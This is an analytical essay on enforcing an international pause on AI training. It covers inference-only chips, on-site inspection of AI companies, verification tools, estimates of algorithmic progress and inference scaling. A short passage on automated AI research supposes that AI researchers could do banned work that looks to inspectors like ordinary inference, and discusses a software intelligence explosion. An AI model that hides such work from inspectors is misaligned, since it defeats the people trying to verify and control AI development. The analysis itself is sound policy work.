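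The demonstration is modest, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model and Taalas had to store its weights at such low precision that the quality of the answers suffers. A frontier model would have to be spread over many linked chips, which is a much harder engineering problem. The HC1's ordinary memory can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust how the built-in model behaves, so a treaty would have to specify whether a model with a new adapter still counted as the approved one.

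Chips that are just good at inference wouldn't be enough, because some can also train models. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, for example, generates about 1,900 tokens per second on the same model, far faster than ordinary chips, and can train too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that owners could repurpose some existing inference chips for training. They rated chips that can only do inference as moderately feasible, needing another one to four years of development.

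The industry is moving towards specialised inference hardware for its own reasons, but this is of limited help in enforcing a halt. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how vendors now split inference into two phases. The system first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which takes fast access to memory. Nvidia paid $20 billion for the inference business of Groq, which makes chips suited to the second phase, and sells racks that combine them with its own general-purpose chips for the first. The general-purpose chips can still train models, so someone would have to design a replacement for them before such a data centre could count as inference-only.

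Holliday also describes a more flexible kind of chip, which could run any approved model but could not efficiently carry out the operations that training needs. It would be more useful than a chip tied to one model, but its limits would be harder to guarantee. Training and inference rely on much of the same arithmetic, so the designer has to restrict something else, such as which models the chip will load. That restriction is only as strong as its protection against tampering, whereas a chip with the weights etched in has hardly anything to unlock.

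Being tied to one model is a serious drawback for a chip in the current market. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026, but analysts interviewed for Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* expected most companies to keep buying general-purpose chips, because a customer who wants a new model would need new hardware. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that a pause would remove much of this problem, since nobody would be releasing better frontier models. I think they are right about obsolescence, but a frozen model can still need correcting. If someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model after a million chips had shipped with it built in, the operators could perhaps patch it with an adapter or filter its answers. Otherwise they would have to replace the chips.

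### Inspectors inside the companies

New chips would take years, but Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown could start without them. They propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

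Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, argue that this would be fairly easy to set up because the companies already monitor themselves closely. They say that most of the companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and that all large computing jobs leave logs. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material for possible violations and then check those by hand. Hiding a large unapproved training run from inspectors with that much access would be very difficult.

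This kind of access would also let governments enforce rules that go beyond counting chips. Inspectors could check whether the largest computing jobs were for capabilities research. Governments could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop AI systems from starting training runs. For post-training, they could measure how much a model improved and use the training data to see which skills the developer was targeting, so that work on safety or medicine could continue while other work stopped. The MIRI draft makes clear that post-training is hard to police from the outside, so this access would be an advantage there.

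Whole-Lab Inspection doesn't cover projects that inspectors don't know about. For those, Choussat and Khoja rely on counting chips. Auditors would get production and sales records from chip makers, compare them with the chips at known projects, and check the results against satellite images and electricity data. Whole-Lab Inspection can therefore replace the advanced monitoring tools inside declared companies, but it needs the same chip census as the hardwired pause.

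Choussat and Khoja expect companies to object that rivals would learn their trade secrets, and reply that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that many do, but perhaps not all. Chinese developers seem to gain about seven months by following American work closely, but they are still six to seven months behind. Part of that gap comes from a shortage of chips, but some of it may come from knowledge that has not leaked, which inspectors with access to the code would see at once. If the agreement later collapsed, both sides would resume with the better of the two sets of methods.

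The precedent for inspecting AI companies is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. It shows that rivals can accept intrusive visits. But AI inspections would be more revealing, because an inspector who reads a company's work logs learns how to build the product, while counting warheads teaches an inspector very little about how to build one.

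### Which monitoring tools are ready

A range of technical tools would check what existing chips are doing, a middle option between controlling the production of new chips and reading everyone's messages. Scher and Thiergart surveyed these tools in November 2024 and concluded that the vast majority needed years of research before they could be used. They still thought governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

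In the general approach, a data centre declares what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of this as they can, and the operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip time is too small for a violation. The smaller the violation, the more chip time inspectors must account for. If a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99% of the work, 10,000 chips' worth remains unconfirmed. If those chips could all work together, they would need more than three years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but only about 28 hours for a run of 10^24. Inspections this accurate would therefore enforce the hardwired pause very well but the MIRI limit poorly.

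Rerunning a sample of the declared work is one of the more promising checks. If an operator says that a chip was answering questions with a certain model, the inspector can give the same model the same questions and see whether the answers match. But this requires a computer that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an Alignment Forum post that covers such checks on inference, first reported that nobody had demonstrated a version strict enough to be sure of slowing training substantially. The post was later edited to say that the necessary measures could feasibly be developed at short notice and to predict prototypes within months.

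The table shows where the main tools stood in the assessment by Scher and Thiergart, with that post as the source for rerunning.

| Tool | What it would establish | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | declared chips stay where they are | usable now | governments must grant access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | many kinds of violation | usable now | someone has to come forward |
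| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | the chips can run models but not efficiently join a large training run | minor changes to existing technology | advances in distributed training |
| Rerunning a sample of declared work | the chips did what the operator said | prototypes | accuracy, and a computer both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own location | rough location without a visit | needs new chips or an added processor | protecting the chip's secret key |
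| Tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | what the chip computes, without exposing the details | under two years to design and test one version | resisting a state that has physical possession |
| Inference-only chips | the chip cannot usefully train | one to four years | some designs could be repurposed |

The tools that are ready now depend on people and access, and the tools that would work without that access don't exist yet, so a government that wanted a halt next year would have to accept inspectors on site. Scher and Thiergart also list projects that have to start early because they can't be rushed, including trusted data centres, tamper-proof processors, inference-only chips, better protection of model weights against theft, and chip tracking.

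A reader of *Is a pause enforceable*, the post that announced Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, pointed out that allowing inference during a pause makes monitoring harder, because inspectors have to distinguish permitted activity from forbidden activity instead of checking for any activity at all. Nearly all proposals allow inference anyway, to keep down the cost of a halt.

### What inspectors learn along the way

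Better tools would not necessarily make governments more willing to be inspected. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, starts from the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

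The article builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The problem is mild for missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive. It is severe for biological weapons, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. AI data centres fall somewhere in between. They are easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military, so an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how a country organises its commercial, intelligence and military computing.

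Better analysis makes the trade-off worse in one respect. Software that detects a forbidden training run from power and network data can also work out a company's research schedule, or how reliable a country's computing supply is, from reports that look harmless. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI might extract from data it hands over today. The article proposes monitoring that keeps the finding on compliance separate from all other information and lets the inspected side check what data left the building. It acknowledges that whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile state is conjecture.

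Under a hardwired pause, chips would be physically unable to train AI models, so inspectors would have much less need to know what the chips were doing. They would check the chips' design and the factory, and could mostly leave data centres alone. The secrets at risk would then be those of chip makers. But this advantage applies only once the old chips are gone. During the years of transition, governments would have to accept the most intrusive monitoring of the whole period, when the monitoring tools are least mature.

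### Whether time favours the inspectors

The trends Barnett describes mostly make a halt harder to enforce over time, but monitoring could also improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to compare the two effects. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which either can secretly resume development and the other has a limited time to notice and respond.

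In the model, a follower that starts a secret project at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a project started 24 months in would need only 5.74 months. As this catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret project takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation is never worthwhile.

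These months come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. In the model, cheaper monitoring can offset faster cheating for a while, but halving its cost once does so for only about a year, well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case. Deterrence is also harder in the model when the rivals are evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

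*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, suggests setting the permitted level of training with this response time in mind, as negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did for uranium. A higher limit leaves less time to react. The Iran deal collapsed, though the post attributes this mainly to politics rather than design.

Monitoring won't get cheaper unless people work on it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof processor in under two years. In 2026, Ansari still found closely related tools among the least mature. One would expect such a delay if few people are working on the problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* assumes that one year into an agreement, governments could have about two years of work behind them and might be able to put more robust security features on the chips themselves. In *23 low-regret recommendations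 for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would be worth it, but they want the US government to speed up work on verification now because their preferred way of slowing AI would be impossible without preparation.

A second reason for optimism is that chips eventually fail or become obsolete. Once governments tracked new production, which Barnett considers much easier than tracking chips already sold, the untracked stock would matter less each year. The main exception he raises is the speculative possibility of a new way to make AI chips without huge factories.

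A hardwired pause would also change Gan's calculation. The response time in his model shrinks because computing power, including the power available for secret training, keeps growing during the pause. If all new chips were inference-only, that growth would no longer help a violator much, and retiring the old chips would help inspectors. Better training methods would then be the main factor still shortening the response time.

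## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

The MIRI draft treaty assumes that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Its first author, Aaron Scher, later estimated a yearly factor of about twenty for developers who are matching an existing model, with an 80% chance that it lies between two and two hundred (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, 2025).

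After two years, the draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would still be fairly strict if the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three a year, but it would do very little if the factor were twenty. In the first case, a run at the limit would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, roughly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. In the second, it would achieve what had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the threshold for a frontier model in California's law.

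### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually call this kind of improvement algorithmic progress, though it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was nearly as capable for its training compute as any model of its time. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on the same benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the compute, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by Scher's calculation. That is a reduction of about fortyfold a year. Under the MIRI draft, the older training run would be illegal, while the newer one would only need approval and monitoring.

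The comparison makes the newer model look slightly better than it should, because the model reasons at length before it answers and so takes more computing power to run than the older, larger one. But reasoning can't explain the whole gain, because the two models also scored about the same before post-training.

The simplest way to get from cases like this to a yearly rate is to pick a capability level, find the models that each set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, and draw a line through them. Scher did this at several capability levels for models released between 2023 and 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell sixteenfold a year at the median level, and almost sixtyfold a year in an average weighted toward levels with more models.

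The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is where the threefold figure comes from. In 2025, Ho and other researchers tried a simpler formula on newer models:

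C = k × log10(F) + b

Here C is a model's score, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). The result depends heavily on k, the number of points a model gains from a tenfold increase in compute, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models in Meta's Llama family. For example, if b rises by 7.8 points a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 a year if k is 10, but by a factor of 36 if k is 5.

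Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. It also includes a personal guess from its author, who worked on some of those estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
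| Ho and others, 2025, formula | mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and others, 2025, lines through models | mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× around his own view of 20× |
| Epoch AI post, author's guess | all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Why the estimates differ

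The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason. Scher's benchmark scores include the gains from post-training, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. He thinks post-training took under a tenth of the total compute for the vast majority of his models. The 2025 formula leaves out models that learned from the outputs of larger ones. Scher includes them because future developers will also train models on the outputs of existing ones.

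The rest is noise, and there is a lot of it. At one capability level, Scher's trend line for the compute required falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

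The critic eventually agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Compute estimates for this year's models should show who was closer. Under either forecast, the compute needed to train a model at that level would have fallen from well above the MIRI draft's ban threshold to well below it in a year.

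Threefold might also be too high. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias their estimate in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than they found. Nearly all the estimates are also less reliable because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and some test questions leak into training data.

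*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, points out that three independent sources agree on roughly threefold to fourfold improvement a year: an estimate by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Amodei, and a study of what it costs to run models. The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, because the cost of running a model is different from the compute needed to train it. The evidence supports "several times a year" fairly well, but not any particular number.

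### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Followers have some advantages because they know the goal is reachable, can copy public methods, and can train on text generated by the leading model. Frontier progress is the rise, due to better methods, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because researchers would need to know how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with today's compute, which nobody has tested.

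The relevant rate for a halt depends on what governments fear. If the best models at the start of a halt are already dangerous in the wrong hands, the catch-up rate determines how soon others could build their own. If the danger lies beyond today's best models, as MIRI thinks, the catch-up rate only determines how soon a violator could match them, and going further depends on progress at the frontier. The lower estimates are therefore probably the better guide for preventing superintelligence. Even those may be too high, because they come from years in which companies ran larger and larger experiments, and a halt would end the largest ones.

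### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that even if efficiency keeps improving, the next dangerous capability is unlikely to come from hobbyists, at least at first. They combine algorithmic progress and falling chip prices into a single quantity, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on compute. This can improve quickly. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

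Such improvements make a given level of performance affordable to more people, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The improvements also let a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous capability appears at a certain level of performance, a company with a huge budget reaches it first. After further improvements, a mid-sized company can afford a model at that level, and eventually an individual can. By then, the large company has a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a handful of large developers.

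The paper also describes conditions under which this doesn't hold. If performance has a ceiling, the leaders reach it and the others catch up. If a leader publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, others can use the model without training their own. And a developer may not notice a dangerous capability before releasing a model, so the first company to reach that capability won't necessarily be the first to discover it.

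Narrow models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools for biological design could help someone make a weapon. A single H100 could finish a run that size in little more than a day, so none of the compute limits in the published proposals would cover it. A halt on general-purpose models would have to rely on other measures to address this risk, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

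The record of general-purpose models mostly fits their account. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it showed abilities in mathematics and coding that earlier models lacked. It scores 21.5 on the index Scher used. Two and a half years later, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored three times as high with less than half the compute. By then, developers with larger budgets had also advanced. But the link between using more compute and reaching a capability first is looser than the account suggests. As Scher acknowledges, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of performance before Grok 3 did, plausibly with less training compute.

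Pilz and colleagues assume that the large developers keep training and so encounter new dangers first, where governments can see them. Under a halt, those developers would stop, and the next dangerous capability would first appear in a legal training run just below the limit or in the largest illegal run that someone managed to hide. Governments would lose the early warning they now get from the leading companies.

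To create a new danger, someone violating a halt would have to achieve a capability that no one has reached even with far more compute. If the best existing model took 10^27 FLOP, a violator who can hide a run of only 10^24 FLOP needs methods a thousand times more efficient just to match it, and even more efficient ones to surpass it. So when a halt begins, new dangers would probably require a detectable amount of compute. How long this remains true depends on whether methods keep improving when nobody can legally run the largest experiments.

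### Whether progress needs large experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where past gains in training efficiency came from by swapping out one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further techniques brought the total to about 76, compared with the factor of about 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

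Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was introduced in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 1/29 to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs, the advantage is a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between a larger model and more data adds another factor of 3.7. Multiplied together with the smaller improvements, these gains come to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year.

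The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the starting point. Across a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the one before, the efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but the gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two. Someone who breaks a halt in 2027 will start from the transformer and can't benefit from switching to it again, so past rates may overstate what a violator could gain.

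If the best ideas show their value only in large runs, researchers who can't do large runs may also never discover that those ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. University of Chicago researchers reached a similar view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reporting that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

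Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence that a halt would slow the erosion of its own limits, but that evidence is thin. Their largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the trend by at least four orders of magnitude to reach 2023 training budgets. They tested no changes to training data or post-training, and no innovations from after 2023. They also warn that nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as large transformers, which could explain part of the gap between the two.

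Better training data is the main alternative to better algorithms as an explanation for the fall in computing power needed. According to the Epoch AI post, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 use fairly similar algorithms despite coming out almost six years apart, yet at tenfold a year the newer one should be a million times more efficient. Better data might account for much of this gain, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. It would also explain why models improved so much in the year before the post even though training compute grew little. Other measurements suggest that data has a smaller effect. One curated dataset makes training ten times more efficient, according to its creators, but most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency.

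If data is the main driver, a halt would slow progress less, because people can write and filter training examples without large clusters. They can also generate examples with existing models, which counts as inference and so would normally stay legal.

The level of the limit also matters. Nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe are available at around 10^22 FLOP, below which the MIRI draft lets anyone train freely. Its ban above 10^24 FLOP would prevent only the discovery of methods that must be tested in larger runs. A ban above 10^27 FLOP, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, would allow almost any experiment short of training a new frontier model. The hardwired pause proposed by Eichengreen and colleagues would restrict this research more, since retiring the old chips would leave researchers with less computing power for experiments of every size.

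### What researchers already know

A halt wouldn't remove existing knowledge. Large companies have become more secretive about what they know. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think the leading companies' methods have since spread mainly through staff who change employers. But other developers still publish a lot, including detailed reports on strong open-weight models, and Barnett notes that leading companies still publish research on training across separate clusters.

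A violator would therefore start with methods perhaps half a year to a year behind the best, judging by the gap between American and Chinese developers. A government with a frontier company on its territory could start with the best methods. For a halt meant to last a decade, the methods a violator starts with matter less than what researchers discover afterwards.

### Whether governments could restrict the research

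Scher and colleagues want the MIRI treaty to restrict research partly because methods steadily improve, but also because they worry about sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have no warning of a jump like that during a halt. Someone might also find an entirely different approach to AI that needs little compute from the start. Barnett thinks governments would probably need at least some limits on research for a halt to last more than a few months.

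Inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to check such limits. Because so few people can push the frontier forward, a secret programme that recruited the best of them would probably attract attention. Inspectors could also look for evidence of banned research, such as an unfamiliar technique in one of the medium-sized training runs that the MIRI draft allows.

Enforcement has obvious gaps. Researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and a government that won't open its military data centres is unlikely to open a classified research programme. Experiments can also be tiny. Gundlach and colleagues were a team of seven, and their largest run used 10^18 FLOP, which would take a single H100 about seventeen minutes and is too little for inspectors to detect by monitoring chips.

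If progress depends on large experiments, this gap is tolerable, because small experiments would produce small gains and anyone testing whether an idea works at scale would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice. If better data drives most of the progress, the gap is serious, because much of the work is writing examples and sorting text, which looks like ordinary office work. Limits on research would probably slow progress noticeably without stopping it.

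### When AI systems do the research

These checks assume that the researchers are people, but AI systems already do part of the work. In its June 2026 article "When AI builds itself", Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent at the beginning of 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure how much research has sped up. Writing code is only part of research, and people at AI companies still decide which questions to pursue. In their draft, Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts that put the full automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033.

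A model that could do the work of a skilled researcher would undermine nearly every check described above. Inspectors couldn't interview it or detect its work by watching for researchers leaving universities, and it would be unlikely to become a whistleblower unless someone designed it to. The shortage of skilled people would also stop mattering, because the owner could run as many copies as the available chips allow. An inspector in a data centre would see what looked like a model answering customers' requests.

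A model that can do AI research is a problem for the hardwired pause, because inference-only chips would run it as well as any other model. Holliday suggests that these chips could be limited to approved models, but that helps only if regulators refuse to approve models capable of research, which may well be the most useful ones. If such models did run on these chips, automated researchers would be plentiful and chips for experiments would be scarce. The scarcity would hold back progress if progress depends on large experiments, but it might not if a very large number of automated researchers can make up for missing experiments with better data or cleverer designs.

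In the extreme case, AI systems improve AI methods, the better methods produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that if such a "software intelligence explosion" is possible, hardware constraints would no longer prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Whether it is possible depends largely on how much efficiency improves each time researchers double their cumulative effort. Progress accelerates if efficiency more than doubles, and the process fades out if it less than doubles. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

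The Epoch AI post explains how the disputes over past progress affect the chance of an explosion. Many estimates of how well research effort pays off assume threefold progress a year. If the true figure is tenfold, research effort has paid off much better than they suggest, and an explosion becomes more likely. But if much of the past progress came from scaling up a few ideas, the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from compute, and an explosion becomes less likely. The post leans towards the view that a lack of compute would prevent the most extreme outcomes, and gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated. That would reduce a training run of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22, which is small enough that the developer wouldn't have to report it under the MIRI draft.

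## Gains in capability without a large training run

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and a developer can also get better results without a new large training run. It can give an existing model more time on each problem, train that model further, or use its answers to train another model. A cap on pre-training leaves these methods legal, so a halt would need other rules to cover them.

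### Giving a model more time

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that answers immediately uses very little compute on a hard question. A reasoning model first writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. The developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt, such as the program that passes the most tests, or have several copies divide the work. Using more compute on each answer in any of these ways is called inference scaling. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the training compute stays the same.

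Researchers express the gain as an exchange rate between compute used to run a model (inference) and compute used to train it. Ord (2025) reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that using ten times as much inference compute on a task currently helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) and Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, on reinforcement learning (RL), give rates for much larger increases.

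| Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3× to 10× | Ord, governance report |
| 100× to 1,000× | about 100× | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| 1,000× | 100× | Ord, essay on RL |
| 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000×, for mathematics and coding | Pistillo and Villalobos |

The agreement between these figures is less impressive than it looks, because Villalobos also co-wrote the 2023 Epoch AI study behind the first row.

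Test scores are a second kind of measurement. Ord read the slopes off charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. Anthropic's first reasoning model improved at almost the same rate on another version of the test.

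Gains from more inference compute often flatten out after it has grown by a few factors of ten, until someone finds a better technique. OpenAI has raised this limit, and its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. More training also raises the limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that further reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks that no amount of inference would have let them complete before. A halt on training would therefore leave existing models with a limit, though better techniques for using inference could still raise it somewhat.

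Extra time helps most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Much of AI research and breaking into computer systems probably fits that description.

Ord estimates that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might, with 10,000 times more inference compute, perform like one trained with 10^27. The MIRI draft would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and Miotti and Aguirre would limit them to 10^27. To ensure that no legal model could use that much extra inference to outperform a 10^24 model running with ordinary inference, the designers of a halt would have to lower the limit to 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in twelve days. The necessary reduction is probably smaller in practice, because MIRI's researchers chose their limit by comparing it with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Both models reason at length,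 so the limit already accounts for part of the effect.

The main drawback of inference scaling is that a company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. With a fixed stock of chips, using a hundred times more compute per task means only a hundredth as many copies can work at once. Ord thinks this would soften the impact of the first human-level systems, which might initially cost more than the people they could replace. He also thinks it would make stolen weights somewhat less valuable, since a thief would still have to pay to run them. (An earlier version of his analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same point without the "somewhat".) Stolen weights would keep their value for someone who needs only a few answers, such as help with making a weapon, and can afford a lot of compute for each.

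Epoch AI estimates very roughly that reaching a fixed level of capability also becomes five to ten times cheaper each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost.

Existing compute thresholds don't count inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary approach all leave it out. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to include it, using exchange rates like those in the table. But training compute is fixed once training ends, whereas whoever operates the model decides later how much inference to run, so a regulator would have to guess the largest amount anyone might use.

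Ord discusses two other fixes. A law could set a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. This would add nothing to the MIRI draft, which already bans every run above that level, but would greatly tighten a ban set at 10^27 FLOP. Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a large inference budget. This would help them control how people use the model but would come too late to prevent its training.

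### Training an existing model further

Models need some training to use extra time well. Developers provide it through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. This can take very little compute. By Ord's rough estimate, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the compute used to train the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Methods that appeared around September 2024 let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million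 on post-training.

Before GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models was about a hundred times larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the trend with GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

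Epoch AI attributes this mainly to time pressure. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had time for. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A limit on each training run would not cover those experiments, though inspectors counting chips would still find the hardware used for them.

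Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon use so much of the budget that companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies at least 10^27 FLOP, which fits the prediction, but it is an outsider's estimate.

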